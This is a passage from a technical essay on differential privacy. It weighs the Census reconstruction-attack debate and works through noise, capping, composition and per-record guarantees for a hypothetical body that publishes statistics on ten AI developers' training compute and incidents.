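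Older accounts give lower numbers because the Bureau refined the experiment after first describing it in 2019. *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* (Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues, 2022) reported that the Bureau could correctly re-identify between 52 million and 179 million people, depending on the quality of the attacker's data. Most of the early critics were responding to those numbers.

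### How much of this was guessing

Steven Ruggles, a historical demographer at the University of Minnesota, objected that the Census Bureau had never compared the results of its database reconstruction experiment with chance. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) makes that comparison with 10,000 simulated blocks filled with people of random age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people, so about 40.9% of records made this way would match a resident on all four characteristics. The Bureau had at that point reported a 46.5% match rate for its reconstruction.

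Ruggles and Van Riper also noticed that the match rate rose with the size of the block. Reconstruction should work best on small blocks, where few records fit the tables, but chance matches are more likely on large ones. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, ran a similar comparison on the 2010 census data itself and found that simple inference did about as well as the Bureau's method. He called his own procedure a "non-attack" because people use census statistics to draw such inferences.

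The Bureau's latest figures support the critics on the national totals. Using the same commercial databases, a guesser who gave everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their block would be right about 76.3 million people, more than the 68.5 million the reconstruction got right. Abowd and colleagues accept that national totals like these are hard to interpret as breaches of confidentiality. But they dispute the 40.9% because their own method uses each resident only once, while Ruggles and Van Riper let several random records match the same resident.

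Their main reply was to look at people for whom guessing fails. They picked out each resident who differed from the block's majority in race or ethnicity, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often an attacker would correctly infer the race and ethnicity of the people it matched in this group.

| Method | With commercial data | With accurate names and ages |
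|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's majority | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Reconstruction after swapping half of all households | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Reconstruction after the 2020 Census's differentially private method | 21.7% | 21.8% |

Chance can't explain the top row, but that row describes far fewer people than the headlines did. In this group, an attacker would be right about 560,000 people with commercial data and 2.3 million with accurate data. Ruggles and Van Riper noted that swapping half the households barely changed the overall match rate, which suggested to them that most matches were luck. They may well be right about most matches, but for the exposed group heavy swapping cut the success rate by almost 20 percentage points and still left an attacker right about three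 times in four.

### Whether an attacker would know which matches were right

An attacker whose guesses are right 41% of the time, but who cannot tell which ones are right, has learned little about any one person. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives the respondents different identities, so a match based on any one of them means little. Ruggles thought that a private investigator who realised most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up.

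The proof about the 97 million people is the best answer to Muralidhar because an attacker doesn't have to choose among reconstructions when only one exists. But it shows only that the reconstructed records match the swapped file. An attacker would need other information to learn how often that file is right about a real person. Abowd and colleagues suggest that a small survey would be enough. The Bureau has since published the success rates itself.

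Ruggles and Van Riper thought it implausible that anyone would bother trying to identify people from census data, because the census asks about little that is highly sensitive and much of the information it collects is available from voter registers and property records. Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, found no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues reply that an attacker who profits from a breach has no reason to report it, and that the Census Bureau's policy is not to confirm suspected breaches in public. These points could explain the lack of documented cases, but they are not evidence that attacks took place.

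### What to compare the attacker's knowledge with

Abowd and colleagues, on the Bureau's side, defend differential privacy's comparison of what an attacker concludes with and without one person's data. Their example is Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white in the 2020 Census, so a reader can infer with 96.7% confidence that a particular resident, Jane Doe, is white. The reader could infer this just as well if Jane had never answered the census, so the Bureau has not disclosed her answer.

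Hotz and colleagues think that comparison measures the wrong thing. People care about the absolute risk, meaning the probability that an intruder ends up knowing their secret, just as a patient cares more about the chance of dying than about the ratio between two chances. Limiting the change does not guarantee a low final risk. At ε = 1, the guarantee allows a reader who is 90% sure of a secret to become 96% sure of it.

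Absolute risk can be high even before the office publishes anything. For example, Jane Doe's race is easy to guess from her neighbours', and no method of protecting her census form would change that. Jarmin and colleagues listed what any measure of risk ought to do, such as give a useless statistic a low score and let an office add up the risks of successive releases. They conclude that no measure can meet every requirement, that the comparison with and without a person's data meets the most, and that absolute risk meets the fewest. They also considered comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after publication, which is close to what a company would ask about a rival.

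Three groups of critics remained unpersuaded and sent letters to the journal, and Hotz and colleagues restated the case for absolute risk. In *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al* (2024), Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, on the Bureau's side, thanked the critics for improving its methods and did not take the argument further.

### How the objections fare with ten developers

The guessing objection is weak here because, unlike a census block, ten developers whose compute runs from 0.4 to 40 units have no majority value to guess. Like the Bureau's most exposed residents, every developer in the example has a value that nobody else shares. The test of leaving one contributor out also shows that C's knowledge of B's 25 units came entirely from B's report. Without that report, the body would have published a total of 75, a top-three total of 63 and a largest value of 40. C would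 have worked out that the remaining developer in the top three used 8 units and would have learned nothing about B.

The objection about certainty also fails, since C knows that its answer is right as soon as it knows its own rank. C doesn't need a commercial database, because everyone in the industry knows who the large developers are. C also has a motive, because training compute is a secret that competitors and intelligence agencies would pay for, and C could work it out with one line of arithmetic. Hotz and colleagues made the most prominent call for caution about differential privacy, but they explicitly left business data out of their argument, so it does not cover this case.

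The dispute over the baseline also applies here, because the harm to B depends on how much C already knew. If public estimates of B's training compute were about as loose as Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips, C would have started with a range of roughly 18 to 36 units, and the three exact figures would have narrowed it to 25. If the estimates were as tight as Epoch AI's for SpaceXAI, C would have started with about 22 to 28, and B would have lost much less. An outsider who started with the wider range would have narrowed it only to 20 to 36, so the release would have revealed B's exact figure to C but almost nothing to the general public.

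It is risky to judge a release by what the best-informed reader already knows. Jarmin and colleagues warn against assuming that data are harmless because some large company already has them, since other attackers may not. For example, B's cloud supplier may know B's exact compute, while C may not know it at all.

The small number of developers makes the Bureau's position harder to apply in one respect. Removing Jane Doe from the census changes nothing that anyone would want to know about Lincoln County, so the Bureau can protect her answer and still describe the county. A monitoring body cannot separate the industry from its largest developer in this way. In the example, developer A accounts for 40% of all training compute, so a reader who learns the industry's total learns a good deal about A.

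## Working out how much noise the guarantee requires

Exact figures would let C work out B's training compute, so the monitoring body has good reason to add noise. But protecting each developer with standard differential privacy would require so much noise in the total that the published figure would be nearly useless. Counts of developers would remain much more useful, as long as the body publishes few of them and nobody needs to tell zero from one.

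### Noise on a total

Suppose the body assumes, before it opens any reports, that no developer used more than 40 units, which happens to be exactly what A used. One developer can then change the total by at most 40, so the sensitivity is 40, and at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 40. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of typical size, is √2 times the scale, or about 57 units, which is more than half the true total of 100.

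With that much noise, 95% of published totals would fall between −20 and 220, 22% would fall within 10 units of the true total, and 4% would be below zero. If the body had allowed for growth by assuming a limit of 60 units, the standard deviation of the noise would be 85 units.

The same calculation gives a general rule. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε, and dividing it by the total gives the relative error. When the sensitivity Δ equals the largest contribution, Δ divided by the total is the largest contributor's share, so

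relative error = √2 × (largest share) / ε

| Largest share of the total | Error at ε = 1 | ε needed for a 5% error | Factor by which odds can then shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (developer A) | 57% | 11.3 | 82,000 |
| 25% | 35% | 7.1 | 1,200 |
| 10% (ten equal developers) | 14% | 2.8 | 17 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.28 | 1.3 |

At ε = 11.3, a reader who gave some suspicion about A a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true could end up 98.8% sure of it. The third row shows how much of the problem comes from A's size. Ten equal developers would need only a quarter of the noise, but the total would still be off by 14% at ε = 1. Publishing the average per developer instead would not help, because dividing by ten shrinks the figure and the noise equally.

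Free public estimates might well be more accurate than a total with a 57% error. Epoch AI's ranges for the chips of five large developers are wide, but the errors partly cancel when the estimates are added. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the sum has a standard error of about 11%. Training compute is harder to estimate from outside than chips are, but an outside estimate would need an error about five times as large before the official total became more accurate.

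Part of the noise comes from using the Laplace distribution rather than from the guarantee itself. In *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Geng and Viswanath (2012) proved that, under mild technical conditions, the best noise for a single number has a density shaped like a staircase, with each step lower than the last by a factor of e^ε. At small ε, staircase noise hardly differs from Laplace noise. For the ten-developer total at ε = 1, its standard deviation is 55 instead of 57. At ε = 10, it is about 15 times smaller on average than Laplace noise. Both kinds are still standard tools, and *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy* (2026) builds its methods on them.

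With staircase noise, the body could reach a 5% error at an ε of about 5.9. The published total could then shift a reader's odds about A by a factor of up to 350 instead of 82,000, which is still enough to turn an even chance into 99.7%. The total would be within 4.4 units of the truth about 39 times in 40, and otherwise could be off by as much as 44 units. That is accurate enough for most readers, but a figure near 100 would also make it almost certain that A's 40 units were in the total.

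A's exact figure can stay hidden even when ε is large. At a 5% error, the other nine developers could pool their reports and still estimate A's 40 units only with an error of about 5. They could tell with near certainty that A was included in the total, but everyone already knew that. Much of the noise at ε = 1 serves to hide A's inclusion.

### Capping what each developer contributes

The body could reduce the noise by capping contributions, so that any developer above a set limit is counted at that limit. With a cap of 25, A's 40 units count as 25, and the sensitivity falls from 40 to 25. But the capped total is always 15 units too low. The table combines the errors from noise and capping at ε = 1 by adding their squares and taking the square root.

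| Cap (units) | Shortfall from capping | Standard deviation of the noise | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| 25 | 15 | 35 | 38.4 |
| 22 | 21 | 31 | 37.5 |
| 15 | 35 | 21 | 40.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 11 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 91 | 1 | 91 |

A cap c between 15 and 25 affects only A and B. Together they used 65 units but count for 2c, so the shortfall is 65 − 2c. The squared noise is 2c². The total squared error, (65 − 2c)² + 2c², is smallest when c = 65/3, or about 21.67, and the overall error is then about 38 units. No cap below 15 or above 25 does better.

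But the number 65 came from the confidential reports. If readers knew that the body chose its cap this way and that the cap affected two developers, they could multiply 21.67 by three and learn that A and B used 65 units between them. B could then subtract its own 25 and get A's 40 exactly. *DP-S4S* (Qiu, Xiao and Yang, 2026), a paper on private database queries, warns more generally that setting the cap from the true largest contribution violates differential privacy, because the largest contribution is itself private information.

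Methods for choosing a cap privately use up some of the privacy loss. Qiu and colleagues describe one that tries every cap that is a power of two, uses part of ε on each, subtracts a margin so that each noisy total is probably too low, and publishes the highest result. This would work poorly with ten developers. If the body tried the seven caps from 1 to 64 and split ε = 1 equally among them, the noise at a cap of 16 would have a scale of 112, compared with a capped total of 67. The body would do better to set the cap from public estimates before reading any reports. A good guess would bring it close to the error of 38, and a bad one would make the error larger.

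Capping also hides growth. Suppose A doubles its compute from 40 units to 80. The industry's total rises from 100 to 140, but with a cap of 22 the capped total stays at 79, so an observer couldn't tell from the published series whether the largest developers were speeding up.

Publishing more often wouldn't correct this. In *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023) note that combining several estimates averages out random error, but that bias, meaning an error that always goes the same way, is hard to remove. They proved that no method of estimating an average can have low bias, low error and low privacy loss at once for every kind of data. If the values have no known limit, the standard guarantee rules out an estimate that is right on average, even when the values follow a bell curve. A monitoring body is in a similar position,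 since nobody can name a safe upper limit for next year's training runs.

Business statisticians have found the same thing on much larger datasets. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) used a close variant of the standard guarantee. They first calculated the errors for totals of 1,000 values drawn from very lopsided distributions, and concluded that even the best possible cap left prohibitive errors. Their measure makes the errors look larger than they are because it divides the squared error by the unsquared total. For a total of 3,000, a ratio of 1 would mean an error of about 55, or under 2%.

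Their test on business data is better evidence. They computed employment and payroll totals by county and industry from synthetic records that the US Census Bureau had supplied for its County Business Patterns series, including only groups with at least 100 establishments. They tried three sets of caps, with employment limited to 1,000, 300 or 100 jobs per establishment. None came close to reasonable accuracy, and most of the totals missed a 5% error target. Those groups had at least ten times as many contributors as the monitoring body would have. Finley, Caruso and colleagues, several of them at the Census Bureau, likewise warn in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) that enough noise to hide very influential records can ruin a release, and they work on guarantees that protect such records less.

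### Why a cleverer method would not help

No method can publish the total accurately at ε = 1. The ten-developer table has a total of 100 with A and 60 without A. A published figure above the midpoint, 80, is at least 20 units wrong for the table without A, and a figure of 80 or below is at least 20 units wrong for the table with A.

Let p be the chance of publishing a figure above 80 when A is absent. Under the guarantee, the chance when A is present is at most 2.72p, so the chance of publishing 80 or below in that case is at least 1 − 2.72p. A small p means frequent errors when A is present, and a large p means frequent errors when A is absent. The best compromise is p = 1/(1 + e), about 27%. Any method with ε = 1 will therefore be wrong by 20 units or more at least 27% of the time on one of the two tables.

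*Almost Instance-optimal Clipping for Summation Problems in the Shuffle Model* (2024) cites the general version of this result. Every differentially private method must make an error proportional to the largest contribution, either on the full table or on the table without its largest contributor. The best known methods come within a small factor of that limit. The limit matters little for a national income survey, where one person's income is a tiny part of the total, but the largest of the ten developers contributes 40% of the total the body wants to publish.

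### Noise on a count

A count of developers needs far less noise, because one developer changes it by at most one. Counts are whole numbers, so the body can add geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise. If α = e^(−ε), the chance that the noise equals z is

(1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|z|

Suppose all ten developers have trained a model above some size, so the true count is ten. At ε = 1, there is a 46% chance that the body publishes ten, a 34% chance that it publishes nine or eleven, and a 20% chance that its figure is off by two or more. The last column of the table gives the chance that a reader who knows the true count is either zero or one guesses the wrong one.

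| ε | Count exactly right | Off by two or more | Zero and one confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 86% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 46% | 38% |
| 1 | 46% | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 76% | 3% | 12% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.5% | 5% |

Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, proved that for a single count, geometric noise serves every reader as well as the best method designed for that reader alone. This holds whatever the reader believed beforehand and however they weigh mistakes, provided that a bigger mistake is never better than a smaller one. Readers may have to reinterpret the published figure. For example, someone who knows that the count must be zero or one should read a published 4 as a one.

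Many readers could live with an error of one or two in a count of ten, because the count would still show whether most of the industry had crossed a threshold. Suppose two developers had crossed it last year and eight this year. A reader who took any published count of five or more to mean eight, and any lower count to mean two, would mistake two for eight 4% of the time and eight for two 1% of the time.

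Incidents are harder because the true number of developers with a serious incident may be zero in most quarters, and the public wants to know when it is one. At ε = 1, the body would publish a figure of one or more in 27% of the quarters with no serious incident. If one developer had an incident, the body would still publish zero or less 27% of the time.

If a serious incident occurs in one quarter out of twenty and never involves two developers at once, a published count of one or more leaves only a 12.5% chance of a real incident. A published 6 is no stronger evidence of an incident than a published 1, since both are exactly e times as likely after one incident as after none.

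Raising ε to about 3 would cut the confusion to 5%, but it could also raise a reader's belief that a particular company had the incident from 50% to 95%. The body can't improve one of these numbers without worsening the other, because when only one company is under suspicion, the public and the company's adversaries want to know the same thing.

The same noise would be negligible in a large count, such as 4,000 incident reports from members of the public, but only if the protected unit is a single report. If 1,600 of the reports concern A and the body wants to hide everything about A, one developer can change the count by at least 1,600, so the noise must be much larger and the error returns to 57%.

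### Publishing every quarter

All these figures are for a single release, but a monitoring body would publish regularly. If one release can shift a reader's odds by a factor of up to e^ε and the next, with fresh noise, can do the same, the two together can shift them by up to e^(2ε), so the privacy losses add up. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) note in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that this bound can't be tightened in general, since for some methods the combined loss is exactly the sum.

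Suppose the body publishes one count every quarter for five years and wants a total ε of 1. Each of the twenty counts gets ε = 0.05, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 28. If the true count is ten, the body would publish a negative number 30% of the time without any correction. The noise on a quarterly total would be even larger, with a standard deviation of about 1,130 units for a true total of 100.

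The body could instead use ε = 1 every quarter. Each count would stay readable, but the total would reach 20 after twenty quarters, and in the worst case a reader's odds could shift by a factor of 485 million. If a secret eleventh developer were in the count throughout, each release would multiply a well-informed reader's odds that it was there by e about 73% of the time and divide them by e otherwise. After twenty quarters, the odds would typically be about 10,000 times higher, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 99.9%.

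Readers can do this without Bayes' rule by averaging the twenty published figures. If the true count stays at ten, the average will have a typical error of only 0.3, and rounding it will give exactly ten about 90% of the time. The body could avoid this by reprinting the old noisy figure whenever the count has not changed, but then everyone could tell from a new figure that the count had changed.

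The body can add less noise within the same total budget if it relaxes the definition slightly. Approximate differential privacy adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how much this saves over repeated releases. In the five-year example, accepting a δ of about four in a million would let the body use ε = 1/16 per quarter instead of 1/20, and the noise would fall from 28 to 23. The saving is small with twenty releases but much larger for organisations that answer thousands of questions.

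According to *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), publishing d statistics under pure differential privacy, each accurate to within a fraction α of the contributors, requires at least on the order of d/(εα) contributors. For twenty counts, an accuracy of 10% and a total ε of 1, the body would need around 200 developers. Approximate differential privacy requires at least on the order of √d/(εα), or about 45. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide, but even the lower estimate is several times the number of developers in the industry.

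*Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, shows that a single release can convey little when ε is very small. Two tables of N contributors differ in at most N rows, so by group privacy the probability of any published result differs between them by a factor of at most e^(Nε). If ε is 1/N or less, that factor is at most e, and the published figure depends only weakly on the data.

For ten developers, that threshold is ε = 0.1, and the quarterly counts with ε = 0.05 are well below it. The probability of any published result would differ by a factor of at most 1.65 between a quarter in which all ten developers had a serious incident and one in which none did. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand would end up at most 62% sure which had happened.

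### What the published figures cannot tell an inspector

Differential privacy is meant to stop readers from learning what any one developer did, but part of the monitoring body's job is to catch developers that break the rules. Statisticians can express this conflict as a test that can either accuse an innocent developer (a false alarm) or overlook a real violation (a missed detection). Kairouz and colleagues proved that the guarantee is equivalent to a set of limits on how unlikely both mistakes can be. As a result, the chance of detecting a violation is at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm.

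At ε = 1, then, a reader who accepts false alarms 5% of the time can detect one developer's extra training run at most 14% of the time (2.72 × 5%). Raising alarms at random 5% of the time, without using the statistics, would catch 5% of violations. If one quarter in ten included a violation, 77% of the alarms would be false even at the 14% detection rate.

The limit applies to every method of analysis and every size of violation. Even if a developer secretly went from nothing to 40 units, a reader of the noisy total could detect the change at most 14% of the time. The same reader would catch an extra run of one unit barely more often than random alarms would. If the body held its total ε to 1 over five years, the 14% limit would apply to all twenty releases together.

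A larger ε would loosen the limit. At ε = 2, with the same 5% false alarm rate, a reader could detect a violation up to 37% of the time. At ε = 3 the theoretical limit is 95%, though ordinary Laplace noise would allow only 75%. But rivals could use the same test to learn about an honest developer's training.

Researchers who detect unusual records ran into this conflict years ago. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding outliers and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and instead publishes statistics about the outliers, such as their number, without identifying them. *DPOAD* (2022), a paper on detecting anomalies in data sent to outside analysts, reports that all earlier attempts relaxed the definition of differential privacy in some way. A monitoring body could publish a noisy count of developers that broke a rule, but at ε = 1 readers would confuse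 zero with one as often as they would with the incident count.

The inspectors therefore have to work from the exact reports, under rules about who may see them, and the body can add noise only to what it publishes. A member government that receives only the published figures could follow broad changes across the industry but could not check whether a particular rival was keeping its promises.

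## Weaker guarantees made for data that a few firms dominate

The total for the ten developers needs so much noise because standard differential privacy hides A's 40 units as fully as J's 0.4. Statisticians who publish business data have the same trouble with large employers, and several have proposed weaker guarantees. Per-record differential privacy protects larger contributors less. Gaussian establishment privacy hides a company's exact value within a range, but not the company's presence in the data. With either guarantee, the monitoring body could publish the total of 100 with a typical error of about 10 units instead of 57.

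### Letting the privacy loss grow with size

Concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the standard guarantee, limits a kind of average of how much one contributor can change the probabilities of published results. A result may therefore shift a reader's odds by a large factor, as long as this is rare. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the limit, and smaller values give more protection. Adding bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to a statistic of sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

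*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, by Seeman and colleagues, replaces the single ρ with a rule that limits the privacy loss of every possible record according to its size. The office publishes the rule so that each company can look up its own loss, but keeps individual losses secret because a company's loss would reveal its approximate size.

Unit splitting cuts large records into pieces. Suppose the monitoring body uses pieces of at most 10 units and ρ = 0.5. A's record becomes four pieces, B's becomes three (10, 10 and 5), C's becomes two and the other developers' records stay whole. No piece can change the total by more than 10, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10/√(2 × 0.5) = 10. A developer whose record stays whole has a privacy loss of 0.5. A's four pieces can move the total four times as far as one piece, and ρ grows with the square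 of that distance, so A's loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8.

The last column of the table describes a reader who knows the other nine figures, wants to know whether the remaining developer is in the total, and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Developer | Compute | Pieces | Loss under the rule (ρ) | Chance of detecting its presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 8 | 99% |
| B | 25 | 3 | 4.5 | 80% |
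| C | 15 | 2 | 2 | 44% |
| D | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| E to J | 5 or less | 1 | 0.5 | 13% or less |

For a single total, the body publishes the sum plus Gaussian noise whether or not it splits the data. Splitting only determines what the body promises each developer. The rule also rounds up to whole pieces, and B's last piece is only half full. B's loss would be 3.1 if the body calculated it from B's exact size.

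The published total makes it practically certain that A is included, but A's exact value is still fairly well hidden. If the other nine developers pooled their reports and subtracted their 60 units from the total, their estimate of A's 40 units would have a typical error of 10, so it would fall between about 20 and 60 in 95% of cases.

The body should publish counts without splitting companies' records. Adding any company changes a count by only one, so Seeman and colleagues compute counts from whole records, and a large company loses no more privacy than a small one. Splitting also causes more privacy loss when a company reports several quantities, because the quantity that needs the most pieces sets the number for all of them. In their example, a farm business with 50 employees and a payroll of $15 million needs only one piece for employment but three for payroll, so its privacy loss is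 nine times the minimum. A developer with modest training compute but a very large stock of chips would have the same problem.

### Making the loss grow more slowly

Finley and colleagues object that very large companies lose too much privacy when the loss grows with the square of the number of pieces. With pieces of 10 employees, an establishment with 10,000 employees would be split into 1,000 pieces and have a million times the privacy loss of a shop with five employees. They propose two ways to make the loss grow more slowly.

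One option is to transform the total before adding noise. The office might take the square root of the total, add Gaussian noise, and then square the result, with a small correction to keep the published figure right on average. Taking a square root compresses large numbers, so a large company's privacy loss grows only in proportion to its size. With a fourth root, the loss grows with the square root of the company's size, and with a logarithm it grows even more slowly. In the paper's example, the loss of the 10,000-employee establishment falls from a million to 12.5 with the fourth root and about 10.6 with the logarithm.

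Those low losses come with a large drop in accuracy. The six establishments in the example have 10,070 employees in total. By Finley and colleagues' error formulas, the standard deviation of the published total would be about 8,800 with the fourth-root version and more than seven times the true total with the logarithmic version.

The other way is to draw the noise from a distribution with fatter tails, which makes large errors more common. A reader who wants to know whether A is in the total compares how likely the published figure would be with and without A's 40 units. If errors of 40 happen fairly often, the figure is plausible in both cases. With Laplace noise, the privacy loss grows in proportion to a company's size. With still fatter tails, it grows with the square root of the size or more slowly.

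The table uses the ten-developer example to show how much these methods would help a monitoring body. It gives losses on the ρ scale, calculated from the formulas of Finley and colleagues, when every method has a standard deviation of 10 on the total of 100.

| Developer | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Noise with fatter tails than Laplace | Square-root transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40) | 8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 80 |
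| B (25) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 50 |
| D (8) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 16 |
| J (0.4) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Laplace noise helps A a little but doesn't help the other developers. The fatter-tailed noise is worse than Laplace noise for all of them, and the square-root transformation is far worse. The transformation's guarantee must also hold for a table in which A is the only developer, because adding 40 units changes the square root most in that table.

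Fat-tailed noise helps when a contributor is many times larger than the noise's standard deviation. Finley and colleagues compared three noise distributions with a standard deviation of 1,000 and found that Laplace noise gave the lowest privacy loss for records up to about 5,500, or 5.5 standard deviations. A's contribution is only four standard deviations, so the slow-growing methods were designed for a more extreme imbalance than the monitoring body would face.

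### Hiding a value within a range

Webb and colleagues developed Gaussian establishment privacy to protect companies' exact sizes. The office chooses a scale and a distance. With a square-root scale and a distance of 0.5, two possible values for a company are close if their square roots differ by at most 0.5. The square root of A's 40 units is 6.32, so values close to 40 have square roots between 5.82 and 6.82. Squaring those gives A's uncertainty interval, about 34 to 47 units.

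A parameter μ (mu) sets how hard it must be to tell apart two values that lie within each other's intervals, which is at least as hard as deciding from one random draw whether a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. At μ = 1, a reader who accepts 5% false alarms could tell that A used 47 units rather than 40 at most 26% of the time. The protection weakens as the values get further apart. The limit rises to 64% for values whose square roots differ by 1, and the guarantee gives practically no protection against telling A's 40 units from zero.

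To publish the total at μ = 1, the body takes its square root, which is 10, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance divided by μ. If the result is 10.3, the body squares it, subtracts 0.25 to correct for bias, and publishes 105.8. Webb and colleagues give the variance of the published figure as 2 × 0.25 × (2 × 100 + 0.25), or about 100, so the typical error is about 10 units.

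This is the same calculation as the square-root transformation in the last table, where A's loss was 80. The same published figure can therefore have a high or low loss, depending on what the body promises to hide. The loss is 80 for hiding whether A is in the data at all, and μ = 1 for hiding where in the range from 34 to 47 A's value lies.

The protection given by the square-root version depends on the units of measurement. If the body recorded compute in tenths of a unit, A's figure would be 400, and a distance of 0.5 would give an interval of 380 to 420 tenths, or 38 to 42 units. The total's error would shrink from 10 units to about 3, but A would have much less protection, even though nothing about the developers had changed. Webb and colleagues set separate distances for jobs (0.5) and for wages (50) in their tests. An international agreement that fixed "a distance of 0.5" without naming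 the unit would let whoever designed the reporting form determine how strong the guarantee was.

A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because every company's interval is the same percentage of its true value, whatever the unit. With a distance of 0.1, the interval runs from about 10% below the true value to 10% above it, which resembles the p% rule in traditional business statistics. Webb and colleagues argue that equal percentages give small companies too little protection and large ones more than they need. They would hide the staff of a three-person ice-cream shop only between 2.7 and 3.3, which is no protection, and would blur Disneyland's headcount by several thousand jobs, far more than the company's own rounding does.

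The next table compares the intervals when each version has an error of about 10 on the total and μ = 1. It also includes plain Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to using an untransformed scale and a distance of 10.

| Developer | Plain noise | Square-root scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40) | 30 to 50 | 34 to 47 | 36 to 44 |
| B (25) | 15 to 35 | 20 to 30 | 23 to 28 |
| D (8) | 0 to 18 | 5.4 to 11.1 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
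| J (0.4) | 0 to 10.4 | 0.02 to 1.3 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

Plain noise gives every developer the widest interval, so a monitoring body that published only one total would gain nothing from the transformations. Widening the logarithmic intervals until A's matched its square-root interval would raise the error on the total to about 15.

The square-root scale is useful when the body also publishes totals for smaller groups. For the seven smallest developers, which used 20 units in total, it gives an error of 4.5 units, compared with 10 for plain noise. The body could also publish a noisy figure for each developer. At μ = 1, A's figure would have a typical error of 6.3 units and J's 0.7, and the ten figures would add up to a total almost exactly as accurate as the one above. Economists would welcome a table like this for jobs at ten million workplaces. For AI developers, however, it would give A's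 competitors an official estimate of A's training compute that was usually within 16% of the truth, while fully satisfying the guarantee.

### Results on business data

On business data, these guarantees perform much better than the standard one. Seeman and colleagues tested unit splitting on the synthetic County Business Patterns records, where even the best caps had missed a 5% error target on most totals. They used pieces of 100, 5 or 2 jobs, with matching pieces for payroll. By employment, about 97%, 66% and 47% of establishments, respectively, fit into one piece. The errors were far smaller than with caps, even for narrow industries. In a separate simulation with very lopsided values, they reached a median error of 10% at ρ = 1, while fewer than 1% of records had a privacy loss above 1.

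For the few records with higher losses, the loss can be extremely high. If establishments are split into pieces of 5 jobs, one with 1,000 jobs becomes 200 pieces and has 40,000 times the loss of one that stays whole. Finley and colleagues tested their methods on 323,402 simulated County Business Patterns records in 1,095 groups by county and industry. They set the noise so that the median establishment, which had two employees, would have a loss of 1 under Gaussian noise. By their formulas, the largest establishment, with 19,589 employees, would have a loss of about 96 million. Fat-tailed noise of the same size would cut that to about 390, which is still too high to hide the establishment's presence.

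Finley and colleagues' transformation methods did worse in the same tests. With the logarithm, at least three-quarters of the totals in every size group had errors above 10%. The fourth root did somewhat better, but three-quarters of totals came within 10% only in the largest fifth. The researchers also set the noise using the medians of the confidential data, which they acknowledge a real release could not do. A monitoring body would have to use public estimates instead, so its results could be worse.

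Webb and colleagues used real confidential data from the quarterly census of employment and wages in one US state. They published several sets of noisy job totals at an overall μ of 2.28 and a distance of 0.5, then converted them into artificial records from which an office could calculate any other table. The square-root method gave a state total that was 6,198 jobs too low. A second method, which bases the noise on a group's largest contributor instead of the group's total, gave one that was 118 jobs too low. With either method, all but the smallest groups were within 3% of the truth. The second method's median error across counties was 11 jobs, but the average county was 4,331 jobs too low, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly exact state total because the county errors should add up to the state's.

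Webb and colleagues then tested synthetic data for New Jersey, with 208,868 establishments, and Rhode Island, with 25,420. Standard protection of whole establishments made the results "fairly useless", even though they gave that method the true size of the largest establishment. The method that scales noise to the largest contributor did best on jobs, but the square-root method did better on wages by industry. They attribute this to a single establishment dominating an industry's wages more often than its jobs.

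The monitoring body would be in that position for every total it published. The method that scales noise to the largest contributor must first use part of its privacy budget to set a noisy upper limit for each developer. If the body split μ = 1 evenly between the two steps, the typical error on the total would be about 12 units, compared with 10 for the square-root method.

In the earlier paper *Utility Cost of Formal Privacy for Releasing National Employer-Employee Statistics* (2017), Haney, Machanavajjhala and colleagues used Census Bureau data that link employers with their workers. They found that standard differential privacy added too much noise, so they wrote new definitions to match what American confidentiality law requires. At ε = 1 or more, errors under these definitions were similar to those of the Bureau's existing methods for many tables, and sometimes smaller, but they remained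 larger for some complex tables.

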